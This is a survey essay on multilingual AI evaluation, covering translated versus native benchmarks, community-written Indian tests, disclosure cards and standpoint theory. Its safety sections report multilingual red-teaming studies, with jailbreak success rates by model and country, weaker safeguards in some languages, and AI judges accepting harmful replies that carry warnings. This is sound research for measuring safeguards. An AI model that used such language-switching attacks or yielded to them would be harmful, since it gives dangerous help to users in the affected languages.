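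Agreement between the model rankings from the translated and native tests depended on the native test's subject. It was highest for native tests whose subjects overlap with MMLU's (a Kendall correlation of 0.89) and lowest for SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events (0.51). Assuming no ties, the translated and native tests put about 94% of model pairs in the same order in the first case and 75% in the second.

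Large models beat small ones on almost any test, so even quite different tests can rank models similarly. These 29 models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to more than 70 billion. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's translated score helps predict its native score after accounting for its size and reading ability in the language. For Skolprov, which combines Sweden's university entrance exam with licensing exams for doctors and other health professionals, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models. Of the seven comparisons, four showed a robust benefit, two showed a marginal one, and SwedishFacts showed no statistically significant benefit.

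SwedishFacts was also the only test without answer options. Some models may have done badly because they had to produce an answer instead of choosing one, so the low agreement may not be entirely due to the questions being about Sweden. A multiple-choice version of the same questions would help settle this.

### The joint exercise in ten languages

Safety tests need separate study, because a model can know a great deal in a language and still be easy to misuse in it. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

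The test set started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Translating them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu added more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on the prompts. A third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgments.

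Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's to be acceptable. The published results don't identify which model is which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, but every language was within roughly 10–15% of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. English did worse than other languages on privacy, so the ranking of languages depended on the type of harm.

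The judging model and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the model under test gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judging model accepted the answer because of the warning. One prompt was a question about whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The judging model accepted a reply that explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer, but the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the plan.

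The human labels have weaknesses too. Each participating body labelled its own languages, usually with few people and little cross-checking, so a strict annotator could make a language look less safe. Legal differences also made some prompts unsuitable. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where that copyright expired in 2016. Most results came from a single run, and two models are too few to say much about rankings.

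The participating countries had unequal control over the testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration". Kenya labelled and analysed the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. Japan and Australia ran their own versions, in Japanese and Mandarin.

### Country-specific attacks and taboos

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *XL-SafetyBench* from 550 test cases for each of ten countries, in one language per country, rather than from a shared set of English prompts. Language models drafted the cases, and two native speakers per country selected the best. Of each country's cases, 450 are attempts to get harmful help, such as advice on a fraud that exploits *jeonse*, South Korea's system of large housing deposits. The other 100 are ordinary requests that hide a cultural mistake. For example,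 a user might ask for help with a plan that includes throwing away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful.

Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models and 27 models developed for particular countries. The figures below are the percentages of attacks that succeeded on five of the leading models.

| Model | United States | Germany | South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
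| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 37.8 | 38.9 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 43.3 | 61.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 36.2 | 45.3 | 63.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 97.8 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted more attacks than GPT-5.4 on the American cases but fewer on the German, Korean and Emirati ones. Grok 4.20 was almost as resistant as the Claude models on the American cases, but more than a fifth of the attacks on it succeeded in every other country. Among the ten leading models, 7 of the 45 pairs changed order between the United States and South Korea. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in nine of the ten countries, and Mistral Large 3 had the highest in all ten.

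A low rate of successful attacks can also mean that a model failed to understand the request. Choi and colleagues therefore counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately. Leading models gave almost none. Country-specific models with fewer successful attacks tended to give more of them (a correlation of −0.81). The correlation is partly automatic, because a reply can't be both a successful attack and irrelevant. But of seven country-specific models on which fewer than 35% of attacks succeeded, four gave more irrelevant replies than proper refusals.

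The leading models recognized the cultural mistake in 69.5% of relevant replies to the American cases, compared with 37.7% for India and 38.5% for Türkiye. Average recognition across all countries rose from 49.9% to 83.2% when a user asked about the same taboos directly instead of within a larger task, so the models often had the knowledge but didn't use it unprompted.

The cases differ by country, so these figures can't show that a model is less safe in Korean than in English. The Korean attacks may be better. The design also selects attacks that worked on three other models, which could favour systems unlike those three. Comparing models within a country is more reliable, since every model there faced the same cases.

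### Separating three causes of a lower score

A model might score lower in Swahili than in English because it is worse at the task in Swahili, because the Swahili items are harder or badly translated, or because the judge scores Swahili answers differently. Researchers can separate these causes by checking the items and the judge before drawing conclusions about the model.

To check the judge, fluent speakers rescore a sample of answers in every language. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are unacceptable in each of English and Japanese. The judge correctly passes all the acceptable answers, but also passes a tenth of the unacceptable English answers and half of the unacceptable Japanese ones. It will mark 82% of the English answers and 90% of the Japanese answers as acceptable, so the model will look safer in Japanese even though its true rate of unacceptable answers is the same in both languages.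 The network's next joint test after the multilingual exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judging models, with their instructions translated into the language of each task.

To check translated items, native speakers review them and researchers compare results across many models. If almost every model passes an item in English and fails it in Swahili, the item is suspect. If one model fails many Swahili items that similar models pass, the problem is more likely the model. If every model does worse on every item in Swahili, researchers can't tell from the scores whether the Swahili items are harder or the models are all weak in Swahili. To find out, they would need Swahili speakers to take the test too.

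Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a statistical model to make these comparisons for 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. It estimates the probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L as

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the first bracket, θ_j is the model's general safety and δ_jL is how much safer or less safe it is in that language. In the second, β_i is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ_L is the difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ_iL is anything unusual about the prompt's difficulty in that language. α_i measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. To put all the languages on one scale, Zhang and colleagues assumed that τ was close to zero for 40 prompts with similar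 results in every language.

A few of the largest τ values came from bad translations, such as "warm a car" for "hot-wire a car". But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, and disagreement between judges was also only weakly related to it. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme τ values and found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to American social security numbers.

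Of the 61 configurations tested, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, contrary to the common assumption that safeguards always weaken in other languages. Only 2.2% of Grok's replies showed incomprehension, so misunderstanding the other languages doesn't explain its results. Zhang and colleagues counted the same model several times with different randomness settings, so the 22 configurations represent fewer than 22 models.

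### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call the property that τ tests for measurement invariance: a score should mean the same thing in every group. *Position* (2025), an argument against giving AI systems tests made for people, uses a definition from 1993 by the psychometrician William Meredith. If X is a test result, then for any level of ability, the probability of each value of X must be the same in every group:

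P(X | ability, group) = P(X | ability).

In multilingual testing, the groups are the language versions of the test. Suppose three models are exactly as good at mathematics in Swahili as in English, but 30 of the 100 Swahili items are badly translated.

| | English score | Swahili, 70 sound items | Swahili, 30 faulty items | Swahili, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 40% | 68% |
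| Model B | 70% | 70% | 35% | 59.5% |
| Model C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Model A's scores of 80% in English and 68% in Swahili reflect the same mathematical ability, so the test is not invariant across the two languages. Models A and B still rank in the same order, because the translation faults halve both models' success rates on the affected items. Model C is less affected by the bad translations and overtakes Model A in Swahili.

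Real models may behave like Model C. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on machine-translated Yoruba questions than on human translations of the same questions. The researchers suggest the models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used the answers of more than 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, to test whether item difficulty is invariant across languages. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, they found that 48.3% of items in MGSM, the set of school mathematics problems, were significantly harder or easier in the average language than in English. The figure was 31.8% for Global MMLU and 69% for its Swahili version. An average-sized change would turn a 50% chance of a correct answer into about 28% or 72%.

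By this standard, neither benchmark is invariant, so a five-point difference between a model's Swahili and English scores could come from the items alone. An evaluator could find the unstable items and retranslate or remove them. But some items may be unstable because they concern something that speakers of one language know better, and removing those would leave the test covering less of that knowledge.

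### Multilingual tests of severe risks

These problems are harder to solve in tests of whether AI could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Few people are both experts in the subject and fluent in the test's language, and the prompts can be dangerous to share with translators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes how developers are approaching such tests in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

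The brief suggests three tiers of coverage: full tests for languages with many speakers or known hostile groups, basic tests for others, and at least a minimal check for languages with little data. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, since attackers can use any language where safeguards are weak, including one they don't speak.

The Frontier Model Forum also recommends writing tests in the target language, checking automated judges separately in each language, and reporting results by language instead of as one total. Developers should test the model alone and as part of the finished product. If the model refuses a request in English but answers it in Telugu, its training may be at fault. If it answers in both languages and the product blocks only the English reply, the product's filters are at fault.

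For severe risks, the important measure is how much the system adds to what a person could do without it. That depends on what is already available in the person's language, so the brief recommends comparing the system with ordinary web searches in that language. The same answer may also be more dangerous in a country with weak controls on biological materials. The brief doesn't report how many developers follow its recommendations.

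### When rankings stay the same

The best argument against worrying about unequal coverage is that it often changes model rankings very little. Dhar and colleagues selected half of a benchmark's items by their difficulty in one language and used them to rank models in another. This ranking closely matched the full benchmark's ranking in the second language, with a typical Spearman correlation of 0.95 for MGSM and 0.88 for Global MMLU, even though many items had changed in difficulty. On MGSM, random halves did about as well. A change in an item's difficulty usually affects all models similarly, and the remaining differences tend to cancel out over many items.

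Rankings are therefore likely to hold when a test has many items, covers subjects that schools teach everywhere, and compares models of very different ability. For example, a translated test can probably show whether a 70-billion-parameter model knows more chemistry in Estonian than a 1-billion-parameter one. But developers and customers mostly compare models of similar ability, whose rankings are the least stable.

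Two rankings can also be highly correlated but have different top systems. *MMed-Bench-IR* (2026) ranked five medical search systems twice, once on all translated queries and once on only those that passed a quality check. The rankings had a correlation of 0.9, but the top two systems swapped places. The queries that passed were mostly in languages written in the Latin alphabet, so which system came first may have depended on the languages as well as on translation quality.

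A stable ranking doesn't show how well a model serves a particular country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted attacks better than the other nine leading models in both the United States and the UAE, but the attacks succeeded more than 20 times as often in the UAE.

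## Cases in which communities wrote the tests

Developers who want local knowledge in a test usually ask local people to translate, check or label material that someone else has planned. A few projects have let community members write the items, judge the systems' answers or choose what the test covers. A person can have one of these roles without the others. For example, a worker may write questions about maternal health without having chosen the topic.

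Three linked projects in India divided these roles differently. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) reported the first. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) described a pilot of its successor, Samiksha, and *Samiksha* (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues) described the full version. Microsoft researchers worked on all three with Karya, an organization that recruits data workers across India, focusing on rural and poor communities. The Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public participation in AI governance, joined them for Samiksha.

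| Project | Languages | Who wrote the questions | Who judged the answers | Who chose the topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pariksha | 10 | Native speakers on the research team and at Karya | Karya workers | Researchers |
| Samiksha pilot | 3 | 15 paid workers | 23 paid workers | Researchers, after interviews with 5 civil-society organizations |
| Samiksha | 11 | Paid workers | Paid workers | Researchers, after interviews with 14 organizations |

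### Pariksha

Pariksha compared 30 models on 20 prompts in each language: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. Writers composed each set in its own language. One Kannada prompt asked why film actors don't become prominent politicians in Karnataka the way they do in neighbouring states.

Karya's workers judged the answers on their phones, mostly by choosing the better of two. They made about 90,000 judgments, because every model was compared with every other on every prompt and three people judged each comparison. In Hindi, for example, 20 models form 190 pairs, so 20 prompts produce 3,800 comparisons. The researchers repeated 10% of these with the answers in reverse order, which brought the total to 4,180 comparisons and 12,540 human judgments, all on the same 20 prompts. More raters make the results on those prompts more reliable, but they can't show how the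 models would do on other prompts.

GPT-4 judged the same answers. Its agreement with people (kappa) was 0.55 on the health and finance comparisons but 0.44 on the cultural ones. People also agreed with each other less on culture (0.50, compared with 0.57), so part of the drop is because the cultural answers were harder to judge. When the workers found invented information in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

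The workers earned 10 rupees per judgment, or about 120 rupees an hour at five minutes each. Watts and colleagues describe Karya's pay as several times the Indian minimum wage. They recorded that the workers were native speakers but collected no other demographic details, so readers can't tell how many judgments came from the rural and marginalized communities that Karya tries to reach.

### How Samiksha got its questions

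The Samiksha pilot covered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam in the summer of 2025. The researchers asked five health organizations what people want to know and what a good answer looks like. They sorted the replies into eight themes, wrote example questions, and had 15 workers write roughly 50 questions each.

The resulting 810 questions are very different from those in a medical exam. One worker asked if it was true that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another asked what to do when older women at home say a mother should breastfeed straight after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. By contrast, *BhashaBench V1* (2025), an Indian test of agriculture, law, finance and traditional medicine, follows professional examinations. The paper acknowledges that this may favour formal education over knowledge gained from experience.

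Samiksha's questions are still not a sample of what people ask. The workers adapted 260 real questions from a health chatbot's logs into each language, but the researchers left these out of the evaluation because many came from the middle of a conversation and made little sense alone. Hamna and colleagues found that the questions written from scratch tended to be less urgent than the ones people face in practice.

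The full version has 23,785 questions about health, law, finance and education. *UPDESH* (2025), a project that creates training data for Indian languages, repeated the collection process to get 4,399 questions and used them to compare versions of its models. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, Sri Lanka has run its own small version of the process.

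### The disagreement over GPT-5

In the full version, people rated answers from 14 models on content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge, each from 1 to 3. GPT-5 came last with an average of 2.43, while the best model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 2.68. Four AI judges using the same criteria ranked GPT-5 first. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect the AI judges give higher scores to a style of writing that people care about less.

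But GPT-5 ranked second, behind Gemma 3 27B, when people chose between pairs of answers. The scoring rule may explain why it did so much worse when answers were rated one at a time. An answer loses one point for one content fault and two points for two or more, and being "repetitive or too long" counts as a fault. Bhat and colleagues describe GPT-5's answers as verbose. A long answer could lose a point for length and still be the better of two.

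The two kinds of rating are hard to reconcile in another way, because the community's judgment of the answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. The average single rating was 2.57 out of 3, which suggests that most answers were good. In the paired comparisons, however, people called both answers good only 0.6% of the time and both bad 23.8% of the time.

AI judges were a poor substitute for either format in the pilot, where their ratings of individual answers had a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's ratings. In the full version, the Kendall correlation between people's and AI judges' rankings of models was 0.27, which means that, if there were no ties, they agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs of models, compared with 50% by chance.

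Community raters have limits too. Workers in the pilot found it hard to judge whether medical answers were accurate, so the full version instead asked whether they would trust the answers. People can trust a wrong answer, especially a fluent one, so the researchers also held workshops with 11 experts from six organizations, who noticed problems that a layperson might miss. The health experts objected to answers that suggested yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor, because someone afraid of a diagnosis might try the remedy first. The experts rated too few answers to check the ranking.

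### Pay, power and who took part

The workers were paid, but the civil-society organizations were not. After the pilot, Hamna and colleagues wrote that they would develop a way to compensate the organizations as the work expanded. The work grew from five organizations to 14, but the 14 were not compensated either. The researchers limited what they asked for, since the organizations had said they could manage a few hour-long sessions but could not write questions and score answers.

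The pilot's 15 workers were a narrow group. All were between 19 and 36 years old, 14 had an undergraduate or graduate education, and all regularly used chatbots. Their ages may be why the published examples of questions about caring for older people come from relatives who look after them. The researchers' example questions also influenced the workers. After an example about snakebites, several workers asked about rat bites. In the full version, language experts rejected questions that copied the examples too closely.

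The organizations influenced the test but did not control it. In the pilot, they stressed that a health chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, because people often leave out important information. The researchers had already decided to test single replies, so this advice did not become a scoring criterion. Experts in the later workshops asked for the same thing, but the full version also tests single replies, and a model that sensibly asks a question back could lose a point for not fully answering. Bhat and colleagues plan to test this situation separately.

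Some projects involve communities even less. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of six tests, says its datasets were developed "with reference to native speaker consultation". It also argues that a test without caste can't claim to measure bias in India. Samiksha, which tests for useful answers rather than bias, doesn't include caste among its published themes. Researchers can therefore include a locally important subject without giving anyone else a say, and broad consultation doesn't guarantee that a test will cover it.

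Samiksha largely solved Pariksha's shortage of questions, with an average of 540 for each combination of language and field. But it still has few human ratings. Nine of the 14 models received only about 1,000 single ratings each, or about 23 per combination if spread evenly over the 11 languages and four fields, so a small difference between two models on Assamese legal questions, for example, means little.

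### The missing comparison

None of these projects shows that a community's questions produce a different ranking from a researcher's. People and AI judges disagreed over GPT-5 after seeing the same answers to the same questions, so their disagreement shows the effect of changing the judge. Uppadhyay and colleagues write that tests made for particular languages give substantially different results from translated ones. One of their examples is MasakhaNER, from the Masakhane network of researchers who work on African languages. But tests made separately can also differ in subject and difficulty, which could explain some of the difference in results.

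A fair comparison would need a second set of finance questions, written by researchers in the usual way and matching Samiksha's in languages and quantities. The same raters could judge answers to both sets without knowing who wrote the questions. To measure the effect of who chooses the topics, the researchers could give half of the community writers a list of topics from civil-society organizations and the other half a list the researchers made themselves.

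If the community's questions and the other set produced the same model rankings, a developer choosing between models would gain little from the extra work. But the community's questions might reveal faults that the other set missed, such as recommending payment apps used in Bangladesh to Bengali speakers in India. The mistake was understandable because the models were not told where the user lived, but the advice would be useless to a user in Kolkata.

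### Disclosure as a cheaper remedy

Test makers who can't afford this kind of project can at least publish who made a test and what it covers. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of details for AI evaluation reports. Evaluators would describe their expertise and background, what they tested and for what use, their methods and their access to the system. They would also disclose who selected and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. To protect privacy, they could describe their backgrounds as a group.

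Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.75 for who they were and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

Forms only help if people fill them in, so *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects the details automatically from existing sources. The system covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the relevant details, though the system may have missed some that the makers had published. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no other party's result to compare it with.

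Evaluation Cards label each result according to whether the developer, an outsider or both together produced it. The labels help readers spot conflicts of interest, but they don't show whether any Assamese speakers took part. The background section of an audit card could show this, and so could the documentation criteria that Nayeem and Rafiei used in their audit. A hospital in Assam could then see that a test may not apply to its patients, though it would still need someone to write the missing questions.

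### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies pledged to publish anonymized findings about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South. Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Indian companies such as Sarvam among the signatories.

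The commitments are voluntary and separate from the summit's declaration, a nonbinding agreement that 88 countries and international organizations adopted. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India’s AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*, companies should publish their findings on usage by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The consultancy expects them to report progress through existing channels, such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework. It mentions no deadline for the pledge on languages.

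Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitments but warn that they could become a box-checking exercise. They want local experts to help design the tests, and they want companies to publish detailed results and tell the communities they consulted what has improved.

OpenAI has published usage data since the summit, including figures for September 2026, which is consistent with the first pledge. But it had already released a large usage study in 2025, so the pledge may not be the reason. Progress on the second pledge is harder to judge. Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed model releases and found few multilingual safety tests, which provides a rough baseline. Repeating the review for releases after February 2026 would show whether companies now report more multilingual testing, though not whether speakers of those languages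 had any say in the tests.

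## Does an author's social position make for better tests?

Projects such as Samiksha involve community members partly in the hope that they will notice problems other authors would miss. None of these projects compared community members with other authors, so the only support for this hope is a more general argument about how people's place in society affects what they know.

### The argument in five steps

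The argument is that an author's social position (their class, race, gender and nationality) affects which problems they notice, and they can only test for problems they have noticed. If people from a narrow range of positions write the influential tests, those tests should have predictable gaps, which authors from other positions should be able to fill.

Each step is an empirical claim that evidence could refute.

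| Step | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Social position affects what people notice | People from different positions examine the same system and report the same faults |
| What authors notice determines what a test covers | Teams with different concerns write similar tests because they share sources, formats and budgets |
| Authors come from few positions | Records show that authors have varied backgrounds |
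| Tests therefore have predictable gaps | Faults that affect absent groups go untested no more often than other faults |
| Authors from other positions would fill the gaps | New authors with the same freedom leave the same gaps |

Calling an omission a gap also requires a value judgment. Few tests cover stamp collecting, and hardly anyone thinks they should.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The people who wrote the best-known question-answering benchmarks are concentrated at a few North American institutions, but little is known about their class or upbringing. Noticing a problem also achieves little if a test's format prevents it from being addressed, as SimpleQA's rules might, or if the people who notice it can only advise, like Samiksha's civil-society partners.

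### What standpoint theory claims

The claim that social position affects knowledge comes mainly from standpoint theory, which feminist thinkers developed in the 1970s from Marxist ideas about what workers' lives reveal about class. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that people at the top of a social hierarchy have a limited view of how it works. In an example Harding takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do the cooking, cleaning and nursing, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work, and these men may come to see women's work as part of nature. A researcher who starts from women's daily lives is more likely to ask why women do this work and how it affects the economy.

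Harding's claim is about where good questions come from. The answers may lie elsewhere, for example in policymakers' decisions. Outsiders can ask these questions too. Hegel wrote about slavery from the slave's side and Marx wrote about factory work from the worker's side, though Hegel had never been a slave and Marx was not a factory worker.

Harding also explains why ordinary scientific checks don't reveal missing questions. When scientists repeat each other's experiments, they can detect a bias that only some of them have, but not an assumption they all share. Checks on benchmarks have the same weakness. Having a second person answer each SimpleQA question could reveal a wrong answer, but not a subject that nobody on the project had thought to include.

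Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, argues that standpoint theory must not assume that all members of a group share an essential nature or that oppressed people automatically know more. Wylie therefore distinguishes a standpoint from a social location. Everyone has a social location, which shapes what they experience. A standpoint is a critical understanding of how that location affects knowledge, and people have to work to achieve it. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, add that people achieve it together, by reflecting on a form of oppression and resisting it.

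Wylie's main example comes from Barbara Neely's novel *Blanche on the Lam*, in which Blanche, a Black domestic worker, solves a murder in the rich white family that employs her. The family talks freely in front of her because they assume she is stupid. She checks what she overhears with a friend who knows the town's Black community and, through it, the white community. Her job has also forced her to become a good judge of her employers' characters.

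An advantage from social position covers only some subjects. Wylie points out that workers in an export factory may know exactly how managers get more work out of them, but not why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia. Oppression often deprives people of the education and information they would need to explain it.

Social location can sometimes make a difference without a standpoint. Wylie describes how archaeologists, most of them women, brought neglected questions about gender into their field. Nearly half the attendees at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, said they had no connection with feminism. This supports the first step of the argument, although other changes in archaeology at the time could have encouraged the new questions too.

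### Where position should matter most

Standpoint theory gives a strong reason to involve the targets of hate speech in testing for it. They have had to learn which phrases are threats or coded insults, and which apparent compliments are harmful, such as the stereotype of the "Strong Black Woman" that Fazelpour and Fleisher mention. The reason is also strong for tests about access to public services, where someone who has applied for benefits while homeless might think to check whether a chatbot's advice assumes that the user has an address.

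There is little reason to expect an author's social position to improve an arithmetic test, because 17 × 24 is 408 whoever writes the item. The author's background may influence whether a word problem is about baseball or cricket, and an unfamiliar setting could confuse some test-takers, but the setting doesn't change the correct answer.

Many tests fall between these cases. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can be valuable even when a question has a factual answer. In one of their examples, one evaluator realizes that a system's output would reveal private information if someone combined it with other datasets. The others don't know about those datasets, so a majority vote would discard the warning. This is a good reason to record minority judgments and ask people to explain them. But this reason doesn't depend on standpoint theory, since the evaluator's advantage is technical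 knowledge that a member of any social group could have.

Fazelpour and Fleisher also warn against treating group membership as a standpoint. A company that adds raters from a targeted group may gain little if those raters have had no chance to develop the relevant understanding, and it may wrongly believe it has solved the problem. They recommend working with community leaders, civil-society organizations and advocacy groups instead.

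### Which mix of authors

*Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) describes three concepts of diversity that can favour different panels of authors, with an example that uses a population of four groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Panel A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Panel B | 0% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

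The egalitarian concept measures how evenly a panel is divided among groups, so the two panels are equally diverse. The representative concept measures how closely a panel's proportions match the population's. Panel A is closer, because its shares of groups 1 and 4 each differ from the population's by 20 percentage points, while Panel B's differ by 40. (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga name Panel B as the closer match, apparently by mistake.) The normic concept takes account of power and history. If group 1 has long dominated decisions and shut out group 4, Panel B is more diverse.

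Standpoint theory fits the normic concept best because it predicts that excluded people will contribute the most. Panel B might therefore be good at finding neglected harms, but it would be a poor choice for writing an answer key meant to reflect the whole population's views, because groups that make up 40% of that population have no members on it.

Diversity can improve a group's work because its members know different things and because it can change how they work together. People in a socially similar group tend to overestimate how much the others already know and hesitate to disagree, while people in a mixed group expect differences and prepare for them. This second benefit depends on contact between members, and test makers often have item writers and raters work alone. Even for groups that do work together, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that reviews of many studies found effects of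 social diversity on performance ranging from positive to slightly negative.

They also discuss an experiment that seems to count against the argument. Engineers wrote programs to predict people's math performance from biographical information. The experimenters found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs, and traced most of the bias to the training data. But the engineers worked alone, on a prediction task that the experimenters had already defined. The names of the variables were also disguised, so the engineers had little chance of noticing that a variable was unfair to some people.

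Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept that many engineers work under such restrictions, so the result is still useful. It suggests that hiring a wider range of item writers may change little if someone else has already chosen the topics and format. An author's social position is more likely to matter when that author helps decide what to test.

### Whether a benchmark author represents anyone

A test maker might also recruit authors from a group to give the group a say. This argument is about political representation, and it could hold even if the new authors wrote no better tests.

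The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished between standing for people, as a portrait stands for its sitter, and acting for them, as a lawyer does for a client. A Kenyan benchmark author stands for other Kenyans by resembling them in one respect, which political theorists call descriptive representation, but acts for them only by pursuing their interests.

Legislators who belong to a group don't necessarily act on its behalf. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, cites a study of New Hampshire, which had the highest percentage of women legislators of any American state. The job paid $200 a year in 1972 and attracted many older homemakers who didn't want a political career. Most of the women legislators did not see themselves as acting for women.

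Mansbridge answers the question "Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?" with "a contingent yes". Shared identity helps most in four situations: when a group distrusts outsiders, when its interests are still unclear, when others have questioned its ability to rule, and when past discrimination has made its members doubt the government's legitimacy. Only distrust and unclear interests give a reason to expect better-informed decisions. Both can arise in AI testing. People may speak more openly about a humiliating experience with a welfare system to someone who has had a similar experience. Few communities have a settled position on how a chatbot should behave, so a test maker can't look it up.

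Mansbridge also separates deliberation, in which people work out what matters, from aggregation, in which they count votes or interests. Left-handed people should have a voice in deliberation about the design of surgical instruments, because they may know something that right-handed designers don't. In aggregation, a right-handed politician who needs left-handed people's votes can serve them just as well as a left-handed one could. Choosing which harms a test should cover is mostly deliberation, while settling its answer key by majority vote is aggregation, so shared experience should matter more for choosing the harms.

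Mansbridge argues that a disadvantaged group usually needs more than one representative, even if one left-handed person could in theory supply the missing information. A single adviser from a community can do little of what several members can do: develop ideas together, support each other against a majority, attend more of the meetings where decisions happen, and show that the group has a range of opinions.

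Even a large panel lacks the authorization and accountability that a legislature has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that formal representation involves both. Kenyans did not choose the Kenyan author of a benchmark and can't remove them. Developers can stop using the test, but they are not the people the author supposedly represents.

Accountability doesn't always require the power to punish. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge notes that representatives whose interests are similar to their constituents' often need only explain their decisions. A benchmark author could likewise publish reasons and answer complaints. But Mansbridge is discussing elected politicians, and an explanation can't replace the election. Unless a community has chosen the author, "knowledgeable adviser" is a more accurate description than "representative". Otherwise,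 a label such as "written by community members" could lead people to stop checking the author's work because the author resembles them, as Mansbridge says voters may do with representatives.

### Objections and replies

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but criticizes the habit of deferring to whichever member of a group is present. A journalist once offered him a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. His parents had entered the United States as skilled workers, and the advantages that followed helped him become a professor whom a journalist might call. The people most affected by an injustice are often missing from such conversations because of that injustice.

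An AI company would make this mistake if it asked its one Nigerian engineer in California to approve a test for Nigeria. Táíwò proposes creating new settings that include the people who are missing, and judging those settings by their results. A test maker might, for example, pay market traders in Kano to try a system and report its failures. The objection is therefore to applying standpoint theory by consulting whoever is easiest to reach, not to the theory itself. The practical problem is still serious, because recruiting people who are hard to reach costs far more than asking a colleague. Even in Samiksha's pilot, most of the writers were university-educated.

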